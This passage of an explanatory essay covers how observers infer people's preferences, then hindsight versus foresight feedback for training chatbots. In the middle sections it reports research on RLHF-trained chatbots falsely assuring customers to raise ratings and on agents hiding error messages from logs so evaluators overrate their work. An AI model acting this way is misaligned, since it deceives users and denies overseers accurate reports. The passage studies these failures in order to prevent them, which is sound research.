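They define learning in two ways. Write R\*(a) for the true value of option a to her, a\* for her best option, and a₁, a₂, …, a_T for her T choices. Her cumulative regret is the total reward she loses compared with choosing a\* every time:

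[R\*(a\*) − R\*(a₁)] + … + [R\*(a\*) − R\*(a_T)]

A *no-regret learner* is someone whose cumulative regret over T choices is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The term refers to these losses, not to whether she feels regret. If f(T) is the square root of T, for example, she loses at most 10 over 100 choices, or 0.1 per choice, and at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

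A *Boltzmann learner* chooses according to the Boltzmann choice model, but uses her current estimate of each option's value in place of the true one. Her estimates improve enough that her largest error about any option at each step, summed over T steps, is again at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T.

The two kinds of learner behave differently in the long run. Someone who loves durian and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5 will still order mango 12% of the time after a thousand meals, losing about 0.05 per meal on average, so she is not a no-regret learner. But her lapses are useful to an observer because they show how much she values what she usually turns down.

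The observer's success depends on what he is trying to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use three main measures of error, each added up over all T steps.

- *Best-response distance* is the reward the person would lose by taking whichever option the observer's estimate ranks highest.
- *KL divergence* compares how a Boltzmann chooser would behave under the estimated values and under the true ones. If these give option a the probabilities p(a) and q(a), it is the sum over all options of p(a) × log[p(a)/q(a)], which is zero when the two agree.
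- *Largest error* is the biggest difference between the estimated and true value of any option.

A small best-response distance is enough for an observer who only has to order someone's dinner from her usual menu. If her favourite dish may be unavailable, the observer also needs to know how the other dishes compare.

### Copying the last choice

For a no-regret learner, a simple method achieves a small best-response distance. The observer guesses at the first step. At every later step, he assigns a value of 1 to the learner's previous choice and 0 to every other option.

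The proof is short. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first guess can then lose at most 1. At step 2 the observer copies her first choice and loses exactly what she lost at step 1, at step 3 he loses what she lost at step 2, and so on. His losses from step 2 to step T therefore add up to her losses from step 1 to step T − 1. None of her losses is negative, so this sum is no more than her cumulative regret over all T steps, which is at most f(T). The observer's total loss is at most

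1 + f(T).

Suppose a diner orders mango for ten meals, then tries durian, loves it, and orders it from then on. She loses 0.4 at each of the first ten meals, or 4 in total. An observer who first guesses mango and then copies her previous choice each time loses 0.4 + 4 = 4.4, which is 0.044 per meal over 100 meals. If the person faces different situations, such as lunch and dinner, the observer can copy her last choice in each one, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

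The observer has matched her behaviour without learning much about her values. Someone who orders mango at every meal could value mango at 1 and durian at 0, or value both at 0.5. She has no cumulative regret in either case, so both descriptions fit a no-regret learner. Because the two values for mango differ by 0.5, the observer's errors under the two descriptions add up to at least 0.5 per meal, whatever he estimates. Over T meals, his total error is therefore at least 0.25 × T under one of the descriptions. His average error under that description is at least 0.25, however long he watches.

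The same two descriptions also prevent an observer from predicting how she would choose if she followed the Boltzmann model. With β = 5, she would pick mango half the time under one and 99% of the time under the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that someone who watches a no-regret learner can hope to find out only the learner's preferred action in each situation. They add that this may not be very useful in practice, because a designer often wants a reward function that still leads to good behaviour when circumstances change.

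### Recovering values from frequencies

A Boltzmann learner never gives up on any option entirely, so an observer can recover more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use what they call an averaging strategy, which treats all of her choices so far as if they came from one fixed Boltzmann chooser. If p(a) is the share of her past choices that went to option a, and there are n options, the observer estimates the value of a as

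σ/n + (1/β) × [log p(a) − the average of log p over all n options].

Here σ is the total value of all the options. The observer has to assume it, because she can infer only the gaps between values from frequencies. With two options, the estimated gap is the same as for someone who already knows her tastes.

This might seem to repeat the mistake of ignoring learning, but her early errors count for less and less as choices accumulate. Take a diner with β = 5 who values durian at 1 and mango at 0.6. For her first ten meals, she believes that durian is worth 0.4, and after that she knows the truth. If her orders match her probabilities exactly, the averaging strategy gives these results:

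| Meals so far | Share of durian | Estimated gap (true gap: 0.40 for durian) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 0.20 for mango |
| 20 | 57% | 0.06 for durian |
| 100 | 82% | 0.30 for durian |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.39 for durian |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's largest error. With probability at least 1 − ε, his error at step t is at most

(2 / (β × κ)) × √(2 × log(2n(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (κ × (t − 1)).

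In this formula, ε is the probability that the guarantee fails. The first term is the error from chance in which options she picked, and the second is the error from her mistakes while she was learning. The number κ is the lowest probability of any option, either in her choices so far or in the behaviour she is converging to. The bound applies once she has tried every option. If f grows like the square root of t, both terms shrink towards zero, and chance contributes more of the error than her learning does.

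The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of meals. For the diner in the table, the rarest option in the long run is mango, at 12%. After 1,000 meals, the formula gives a 95% confidence bound on the error of about 0.55, which is large given that her values are 0.6 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.06 takes around 100,000 meals, or about 90 years at three meals a day. Judging by the table, the actual error will usually be much smaller than the bound.

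Dividing by κ also means that careful choosers are harder to learn from. Someone with β = 20 who finds durian worthless and values mango at 0.6 will order durian about once in 160,000 meals. An observer will quickly see that she prefers mango, but will have almost no evidence of how much she prefers it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarise their results by the kind of learner and the measure of error.

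| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Copying her last choice loses at most 1 + f(T) | Open; conjectured |
| How she would choose under the Boltzmann model | Impossible in general | Open; conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible in general | Averaging, once she has tried everything |

They conjecture that for a Boltzmann learner some method keeps the total KL divergence to at most a constant times β√(nT), with a similar bound when she faces several situations. They prove that such a bound would also limit the best-response distance. The averaging result already implies a weaker limit, because if an observer's estimates are all within δ of the truth, the option he ranks highest is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The conjectured bounds would improve on this because they contain no κ, so options she rarely chooses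 would not weaken them.

Neither model closely describes people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that perfect Boltzmann behaviour requires a person to estimate the value of every option perfectly, and they leave learners with more human limits to future work. They also leave open what happens when the same option varies in value, as most fruit does.

### What the guarantees need

These results require that a person choose repeatedly and be able to tell how good each choice was, which is true of fruit and films more often than of major decisions. The diner knows within seconds whether she likes durian, but someone who follows advice about her pension may not find out for thirty years whether it was good. Until then, she has to decide whether to keep the adviser based on something else, such as how confident he sounds.

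Her taste has to stay the same while she learns about it. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish preference discovery from acquired taste and from habit formation, in which someone becomes more motivated to do a thing without necessarily liking it more. All three can produce the same record of increasingly frequent durian orders. If she is acquiring a taste for it, an average over her past orders mixes several reward functions, and the observer's estimate will lag behind her current one. This can be a problem even for ice cream, since Kahneman and Snell's volunteers changed how much they liked a food within eight days.

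She also has to try enough of the options, and evidence suggests that people often don't. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online experiment in which 646 people spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds. They could buy bread, which was always available and worth 65 points, or whichever of ten fictional fruits were for sale. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. Participants started with a guess of each fruit's value that could be off by up to 25 or 49 points, depending on their group, and learned the true value only by buying at least one unit. Their points determined their pay.

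Among people who played 20 rounds, only half had tried everything by the end, but 75% bought nothing new in the last five rounds, so some people had settled into their choices without knowing all their preferences. About 33% had tried every fruit that initially looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was better. These people had little reason to try anything else unless they valued the information for its own sake, so they could have kept losing points indefinitely. The figure falls to 12% if we count only people who had also tried every fruit that a very far-sighted player might have thought worth testing.

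Participants also became too pessimistic. When someone overestimated a fruit, she tended to buy it and discover her mistake, but when she underestimated it, she left it alone and never found out. At the start, guesses were too high about as often as too low, but by round 20, people underestimated the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average.

The experiment gave people their tastes as numbers on a screen, so it tested whether they would explore, not how they learn from real food. Its results are still a reason to be cautious about the no-regret assumption. A diner who expects durian to be worth 0.4 and never tries it, though she would have loved it, loses 0.4 at every meal. Her cumulative regret grows in proportion to T, and an observer who copies her loses just as much. Her orders look the same as those of someone who knows what she wants. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025),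 in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, argue that people's choices eventually stabilise but need not match their true preferences, and that people are less likely to learn about things that are rare or expensive.

### Paying to choose later

Economists can also detect that someone is unsure of her tastes by asking her to choose between menus from which she will pick something later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who never mind having extra options and who sometimes strictly prefer a menu with two items to a menu with either one alone. Someone certain of her future tastes would have no reason for that strict preference, because she would already know which item she would pick. Kreps proved that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

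The newcomer to durian is a good example. Suppose a restaurant lets her taste durian before she orders, and the taste tells her everything she needs to know. With probability 0.4 she will love it and order durian, which is worth 1. With probability 0.6 she will order mango, which is worth 0.6. Before the taste, the menu is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

to her, compared with 0.6 for a menu that has only mango. She would therefore give up as much as 0.16 to keep the choice open. The regular, who is certain that durian is worth 0.4 to him, would order mango from either menu and would pay nothing. (Both figures leave out the random errors of the Boltzmann model.) This resolves the puzzle of the two diners.

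Under Kreps's result, different sets of possible future tastes could explain the same choices between menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) removed most of this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting menus include lotteries. They showed that the set of future preferences a person considers possible is then essentially unique, and that its size measures how uncertain she is. Dekel and colleagues later published a corrigendum with counterexamples to two of the original theorems, which they repaired by strengthening the axioms.

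*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) shows that the standard models can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely she is to have each taste. A small chance that she will care a great deal about what she eats has the same effect on her choice of menu as a large chance that she will care a little. Sadowski separates the two by letting the person's choice between menus depend on observable facts about the world.

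Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, assumes instead that one outcome is best for her and another is worst, whatever her other tastes turn out to be. These two outcomes fix a scale on which a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability b, and otherwise the worst, is worth exactly b. The observer can offer menus that pair durian with such lotteries and find out what each menu is worth to her. If b is between 0 and 1, the newcomer values the menu at 0.4 + 0.6 × b, since she will choose durian if she loves it and the lottery if she doesn't. The regular values it at 0.4 or b, whichever is larger.

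| Value of the lottery (b) | Menu's worth to the newcomer | What she would pay for the choice | Menu's worth to the regular | What he would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each time b rises by 0.2, the menu's worth to the newcomer rises by 0.12, or 0.6 times as much. That 0.6 is her probability that durian will turn out to be worth less than the lottery. If she considered more values possible, the rate would change at each of them, so an observer with enough menus could recover every value she thinks durian might have and the probability she gives it. He still couldn't learn from her choices whether she will love durian, because she doesn't know that yet.

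Designers rarely see people choose between menus, but Cooke shows that they can sometimes detect the same uncertainty from ordinary purchases if they know whether the person will face the choice again. Suppose Alice knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, which has just arrived in her city. Expecting to walk to work from tomorrow, she takes the bus this morning. During the day, she learns that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She still thinks the bus is probably better, but by trying Uber now she can learn which to take in future. An observer who treated each trip as a simple preference would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind.

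The same reasoning applies to the newcomer if she can learn about durian only by ordering it. Ordering it tonight lowers her expected value by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 but improves each later meal by 0.16 on average. If she has one more meal after tonight, she should order mango. If she has two, she gains 0.32 and should order durian. The regular should order mango in both cases. If someone orders durian at the start of a holiday and mango on the last night, that is some evidence that she was trying durian out, though she may also have just disliked it.

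Cooke proves that, in this model, someone unsure how much she will like a thing will always be willing to try it instead of some sure alternative that she expects to be slightly better. He suggests looking for this in medicine, since patients respond very differently to the same antidepressant. If a doctor gives one drug to a patient who will come back regularly and another to a patient with the same symptoms whom she doesn't expect to see again, the doctor may be experimenting on the first patient's behalf.

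How much people will pay for more options doesn't always show how uncertain they are about their tastes. Some prefer a smaller menu because they fear temptation, like the simulated walkers who took a longer route to avoid the Donut Store, and Dekel and colleagues allow for this in their model. Others don't realise that their tastes may surprise them. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* shows that an observer can detect this by comparing a person's choice of menu with what she later picks from it. If she refuses to pay anything to keep durian on the menu but often orders it when it is there, she failed to foresee one of her own tastes.

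### Decisions that people make once

Very little of this helps with a decision such as having a first child, where T is 1. An observer who copies the person's last choice has nothing to copy. The bound of 1 + f(T) still holds, but it is uninformative because no single choice can lose more than 1 on this scale. The averaging strategy can't start until the person has tried every option. In Giles and Chan's example, the observer learns nothing from the learner's first press. The impossibility result still applies, because one choice leaves the value of everything else as uncertain as a thousand identical choices would.

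Observing many people who each decide once doesn't show how a person learns what she likes, because each of them decides before she has had any feedback of her own. Parents who go on to have a second child know something about parenthood, so their second decision is better evidence than their first. But they can't undo the first decision if they disliked the result, whereas a diner can stop ordering a dish. They are now choosing between one child and two, and having the first child may have changed the values they use to choose.

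Choices between menus fail here for a similar reason. The newcomer would pay 0.16 only because she can learn her taste before she has to choose. If the restaurant doesn't allow tasting and she will eat there only once, she will order mango from either menu, so adding durian is worth nothing to her or to the regular. Someone who pays to freeze her eggs reveals that she thinks she may want a child later, perhaps because her circumstances or feelings may change. She doesn't reveal how unsure she is about what being a parent would be like, since she won't learn that by waiting.

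## Collecting judgements after the outcome

An observer learns little from a decision that someone makes only once, but he can ask her later how it turned out. Developers of language models usually collect only foresight feedback, which people give before they know the outcome. Hindsight feedback is a judgement someone gives after living through the outcome or seeing a simulation of it. It is good for correcting mistakes about facts, such as whether a television has the right screen. It helps much less when the person doesn't know her own taste, especially if the outcome is only simulated.

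### How early ratings reward raised expectations

Suppose a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot about a model whose description doesn't give the resolution. Suppose also that 30% of such televisions have 8K, and that buying one with 8K is worth 1 to her, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says it doesn't know the resolution, her expected value from buying is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so she doesn't buy the television. If the chatbot assures her that it has 8K, she becomes 95% sure that it does, so her expected value rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 and she buys it.

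If she rates the chatbot at this point, she will probably score the false assurance higher than she would have scored the honest answer. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whether or not she ends up with a better television. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem arises in RLHF whenever ratings depend on predictions that the model's own answers can influence.

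They compare two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K. Let U(s) be what the customer would get on average in that state, given what she decides to do after the conversation. Then

foresight value = the sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = the sum over all s of p(s) × U(s).

Here b(s) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation. The other probability, p(s), comes from a world model (a model that predicts outcomes), and the developer can keep the conversation out of its input. A chatbot's answer can change U(s) in both formulas by changing what she buys. It can also change b(s), but not p(s).

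If the world model's odds are correct, the false assurance has a foresight value of 0.9 and a hindsight value of −0.4. The honest answer scores 0 on both. Training on foresight therefore favours the false assurance, while training on hindsight favours the honest answer.

The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it put the chance of 8K at 40%, the false assurance would have a hindsight value of −0.2, still lower than the honest answer's. At 60%, the value would be 0.2, which is higher than the honest answer's. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause such errors, because nothing it tells the customer reaches the world model.

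### Training on simulated outcomes

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows.

1. A chatbot answers a simulated customer's questions about three products. It has a table of the products' features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer, played by a larger language model, reasons about the conversation and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model supplies the outcome. With partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the product she bought meets her requirement. With oracle hindsight, she receives all the information about the outcome.
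4. She compares the service with that of a second chatbot and picks the one she found more satisfactory.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

The RLHF version leaves out step 3. Liang and colleagues used a language model to make 10,000 training comparisons in each of three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses). To check the model's judgements, they asked people to compare the same chatbots in ten scenarios, with 30 people for each. The majority agreed with the model in all ten, but this is a small test, and a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed.

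They also scored what the customer ended up with, which they call true utility. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product she buys doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. In the shopping setting, one small model trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average true utility was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, instead of relying on a model ten times its size, true utility was still 0.12.

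Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, one trained with RLHF and the other with partial hindsight, on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used each chatbot. The researchers gave every participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and hid the products' features. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

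| | Trained with RLHF | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. After the outcome, people who had used the RLHF chatbot lowered their ratings by more than a point, while users of the other chatbot hardly changed theirs.

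The experiment is good evidence about the effect of missing facts. The researchers told participants exactly what they wanted, so participants lacked only information about the products. The experiment doesn't test whether hindsight helps people who are unsure of their own tastes. Participants never used the televisions, and the median participant finished everything in just under five minutes, so the "later" rating came only minutes after the first. The restaurant simulations have the same limit, because a restaurant's features were facts such as where it got its beef, and didn't include the experience of eating there.

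### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A rating given after the outcome can still be wrong if the person sees only part of that outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for RLHF. In the paper, the evaluator judges finished work but has to guess some of what happened.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the user judges its work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt is worth 0 and a failed attempt is worth −1. If the user sees an error message, she values the result at −1. If the log contains nothing about the program, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent failed and hid the error and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she values the result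 at −0.1. If half of all attempts succeed, attempts look worth 0 on average when errors are visible and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 when they are hidden. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, even though this doesn't make any more installations succeed and leaves the user to find out for herself why the program won't run.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's work looks better to the evaluator than the best possible work would, and on average she overestimates it by more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent makes its work worse to stop her underestimating it. For example, a suspicious user may assume that an agent did nothing if its log shows no output after a success. RLHF can then train the agent to print a long log of every step, which the user would rather not read.

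They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and if neither the behaviour that RLHF favours nor the best behaviour is optimal by the other's standard. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from someone who follows the Boltzmann choice model, so neither more data nor more careful evaluators would prevent the problem.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that it did. The developer can learn only a weighted average of the two values from her choices, just as one can learn only an average over the ways durian might taste to a newcomer from her orders. If that average is 1, both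 kinds of success might be worth 1, or success with error messages switched off might be worth 5 and ordinary success 0, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. An agent trained on the second set of values would always switch off error messages.

In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. Standard RLHF never found the best action. The other version found it in three simulations, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the simulated user's choices didn't determine which action was best.

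*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* builds on this work and suggests a simpler precaution when the evaluator can't see everything, which is to train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. If the developer trains it on the full record instead, it may learn to give high scores to hidden failures, because people gave high scores to the logs that concealed them.

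Chatbot developers also have incomplete information, because they can't see a user's goals, beliefs or mood. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* points out that a reward model based only on the latest messages or clicks can't distinguish between users who type the same thing for different reasons. A reward model that estimates users' hidden states from the whole history can tell them apart, but whether its scores are more accurate depends on how good those estimates are and how much data it has.

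### Early and late ratings of real assistants

The largest study of users' ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It used automated classifiers to look for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

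The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the classifiers flagged as a moderate or severe risk. But when there were signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's words and it had gone badly, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When there were signs that users had come to believe something false, the thumbs-up rate was above average, and most of these users still believed it.

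These ratings are weak evidence about hindsight, because very few came after the user had seen what happened. Regret was also one of the signs the classifiers looked for, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. The researchers had no ratings of what the chatbot could have written instead, and they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude would still count as satisfied.

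They also tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest, from as many as 32, didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers, but didn't increase it much either. The reward model was therefore less biased towards these answers than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

To find out how opinions change, researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and randomly assigned participants to them. After each conversation, participants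 rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A single rating after the first session would have ranked the two kinds correctly but shown a difference almost three times as large as the later one. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between warm and cold versions at any stage.

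People came to like the chatbot less without wanting it less. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster for the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. For 23.0% of participants, this sadness grew while their liking fell. Some of these individual trends may be due to chance, since each person answered the question only four times. But the pattern was more common with warm versions, by about one extra person in every 23.

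After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues had also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. In the first session, people liked the personal conversations 3.9 points more than the political ones. Over the month, they found the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful, and the people who had them ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower. That difference in health is tiny, but the first-session ratings favoured the topic with the worse outcome.

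In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on each of five days. For some people the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for others it had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire, and for the rest it had no personal information. The researchers found that changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. A developer who had given everyone the personalised chatbot could easily have credited personalisation with changes that would have happened anyway.

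### What later judgements leave out

Someone who looks back on a month of conversations has to rely on memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call the resulting judgement remembered utility, and describe evidence that it depends mainly on the most intense moment and the end, and hardly at all on how long the experience lasted. Suppose a user's enjoyment is 70 out of 100 in each of nineteen conversations and 20 in the last. Her average is 67.5, but if she remembers only the best moment and the end, and gives them equal weight, she will report 45. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by asking after every conversation, but a user rating a conversation that has just ended can't yet know whether the advice was any good.

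A later rating also depends on how much the user has adapted by then. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress fell by 9.84 points in the group that used this chatbot and by 7.26 points in the control group. Almost three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, but a user asked after a month might sincerely credit the chatbot with all of it.

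People may also talk themselves into approving of what they did. Someone who has spent $1,500 on a television has a reason to decide that she chose well, and a stronger one if the shop won't take it back. The ostomy patients who couldn't have their operation reversed were more satisfied than those who could. A high rating can therefore mean that the advice was good, that she has come to accept the result, or that she hasn't discovered the mistake, as with the Claude users who still held false beliefs. When an experience has changed what she values, there is also the question of whether her new approval should count.

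Even an honest and accurate report covers only the path that the person took. Liang and colleagues give an example in which their own method fails for this reason. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommends one at $950 and doesn't mention that another with adjustable racks sells for $770. Afterwards, the customer learns only that his dishwasher has adjustable racks, so he has no reason to complain, although his true utility is 770/950, or about 0.81.

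People who take no action may learn nothing new. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no television met her requirement, she would have had no reason to lower its score. Similarly, an adviser who always recommends mango will never find out who would have loved durian.

Waiting for outcomes takes time, and people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them, or 37.1%, answered a second survey, and 108 of these no longer used chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who left. If 80% of the 439 had been glad they used the service, then without any such assumptions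 the share among all 1,182 could have been anywhere from 30%, if none of the others were glad, to 93%, if all of them were.

Some outcomes also continue for much longer than a year. Liang and colleagues prove that a judgement based on a long enough period of hindsight comes close to one based on the whole future, but the length needed depends on how much the person cares about later events. If each month counts γ times as much as the one before, the months after month N can still contain a share γ^(N+1) of the greatest possible total value. The share beyond the first year can be about 25% with γ = 0.9 and about 88% with γ = 0.99. After a year, someone with γ = 0.9 would know most of what matters to them about a new job, but someone with γ = 0.99 would still not know most of the value of becoming a parent.

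### Simulating a first taste

Simulation avoids the delay, and it works for televisions because someone can look up the resolution, but it doesn't work for durian. The designer could use a simulation to tell a diner that durian is creamy and smells of onions, but that may not help her know whether she would like it. To tell her that she loved it, the designer would have to assume the answer they wanted to learn from her.

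This assumption enters the formulas where Liang and colleagues average over possible states of the world but treat the person's preferences as fixed, and as unknown only to the AI system. If a diner is also unsure of her own taste, the simulator has to average over the tastes she might turn out to have. Suppose the best available estimate is her own, a 40% chance that she will love durian. The average value across many simulations then equals what she expected beforehand, so the designer learns nothing new about her from thousands of simulated meals.

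Liang and colleagues suggest personalising the simulations with what is known about each user's preferences. This could make the simulated verdict more likely to be right, but it would still be a prediction. Before training on it, a developer should test it against reports from people who have eaten durian.

A simulation can remind people of things they overlook. Someone comparing two jobs might read an account of an ordinary Tuesday in each, including the journey home, and notice that she had been thinking only about the salaries. But her judgement would still be a forecast of how each day would feel, so the designer should record it as foresight feedback.

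### Timing and wording the questions

A designer who wants to use later judgements can avoid many of these problems by planning the questions in advance.

1. Decide when the person will be able to judge. A diner can judge durian after one meal, but a user who follows career advice may need a year. If she can't judge before the project ends, record that the outcome is unknown instead of treating her early rating as final.
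2. Ask the same people the same question on the same scale, before and after the outcome. Otherwise, a change in wording or in who answers can look like a change of mind.
3. Ask about the advice and about life in general separately. "How useful was the advice about your job?" and "How satisfied are you with your life?" can have very different answers, as they did for students asked about an election.
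4. Ask separately about liking, wanting and usefulness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, these moved in different directions.
5. Specify what the person might regret. Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure whether people regretted what they had told the chatbot, while Liang and colleagues measured whether buyers wanted to return a product. A user may be glad she followed some advice and still wish she hadn't described her marriage to get it.
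6. Ask more than once. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, measured people's mood after two, four and six weeks. Users reported more positive emotion than the control group at week 4, and the difference was larger at week 6, so a single early survey could have missed most of the benefit.
7. Tell people about the alternatives before the later rating, where the facts are available. The customer with the $950 dishwasher should learn about the one at $770.
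8. Include people who ignored the advice or bought nothing, and keep a randomly chosen control group that didn't use the system.
9. Check what people do once they are free to stop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either word games or conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and checked four weeks later whether they still used them. Continued use isn't proof of value, because people can want a chatbot more while liking it less.
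10. Compare the early ratings of people who answered the later survey with those of people who didn't. If the two groups already differed at the start, the late average probably describes an unusual group.

The simplest measure of the gap is each person's early rating minus their late one, averaged over everyone who gave both. In Liang and colleagues' study, subtracting the average late rating from the average early one gives a gap of 3.74 − 2.65 = 1.09 for the RLHF chatbot and 3.69 − 3.71 = −0.02 for the one trained with hindsight. A small gap isn't enough to recommend a system, because people might dislike it equally at both times. The designer should therefore report the late ratings as well.

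For training, the change in the difference between two systems' ratings matters more than the change in either rating. If people lowered every rating by one point after the outcome, a reward model trained on comparisons would be unaffected, since the Boltzmann formula uses only the differences between options. In the shopping study, the RLHF chatbot scored 0.05 points higher than the other chatbot in the early ratings but 1.06 points lower in the late ones. A reward model trained on the early ratings would have learned to prefer the wrong chatbot.

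## Deciding whether the earlier or the later judgement counts

In the shopping study, people's later ratings deserved more weight because by then people had found out whether their televisions met a requirement that hadn't changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when someone's preferences change only because she has learned more or thought harder, an AI system can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. They contrast this with genuine changes in her values, which can come from gradual drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience. In those cases, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so the system can't determine which it should follow by collecting more data about either.

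### Staying or going

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move abroad for good. She values staying at 7 and going at 2, mainly because she wants to live near her friends. But she expects life in the new country to change what she cares about, so that she would value going at 9 and staying at 3.

| | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 7 | 2 |
| The self she would become by going | 3 | 9 |

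("Self" here means a person at a particular time, with the values she has then.) Assume that she is right about all four numbers.

Her present self prefers staying by 5 points, and the person she would become if she went prefers going by 6. If she instead compares how satisfied she would be with each path after taking it, going scores 9 and staying scores 7, because she would judge staying by her present values and going by her new ones.

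She could also combine the two selves' judgements, giving her present self a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and her would-be self the remaining 1 − w:

staying: 7w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 4w

going: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

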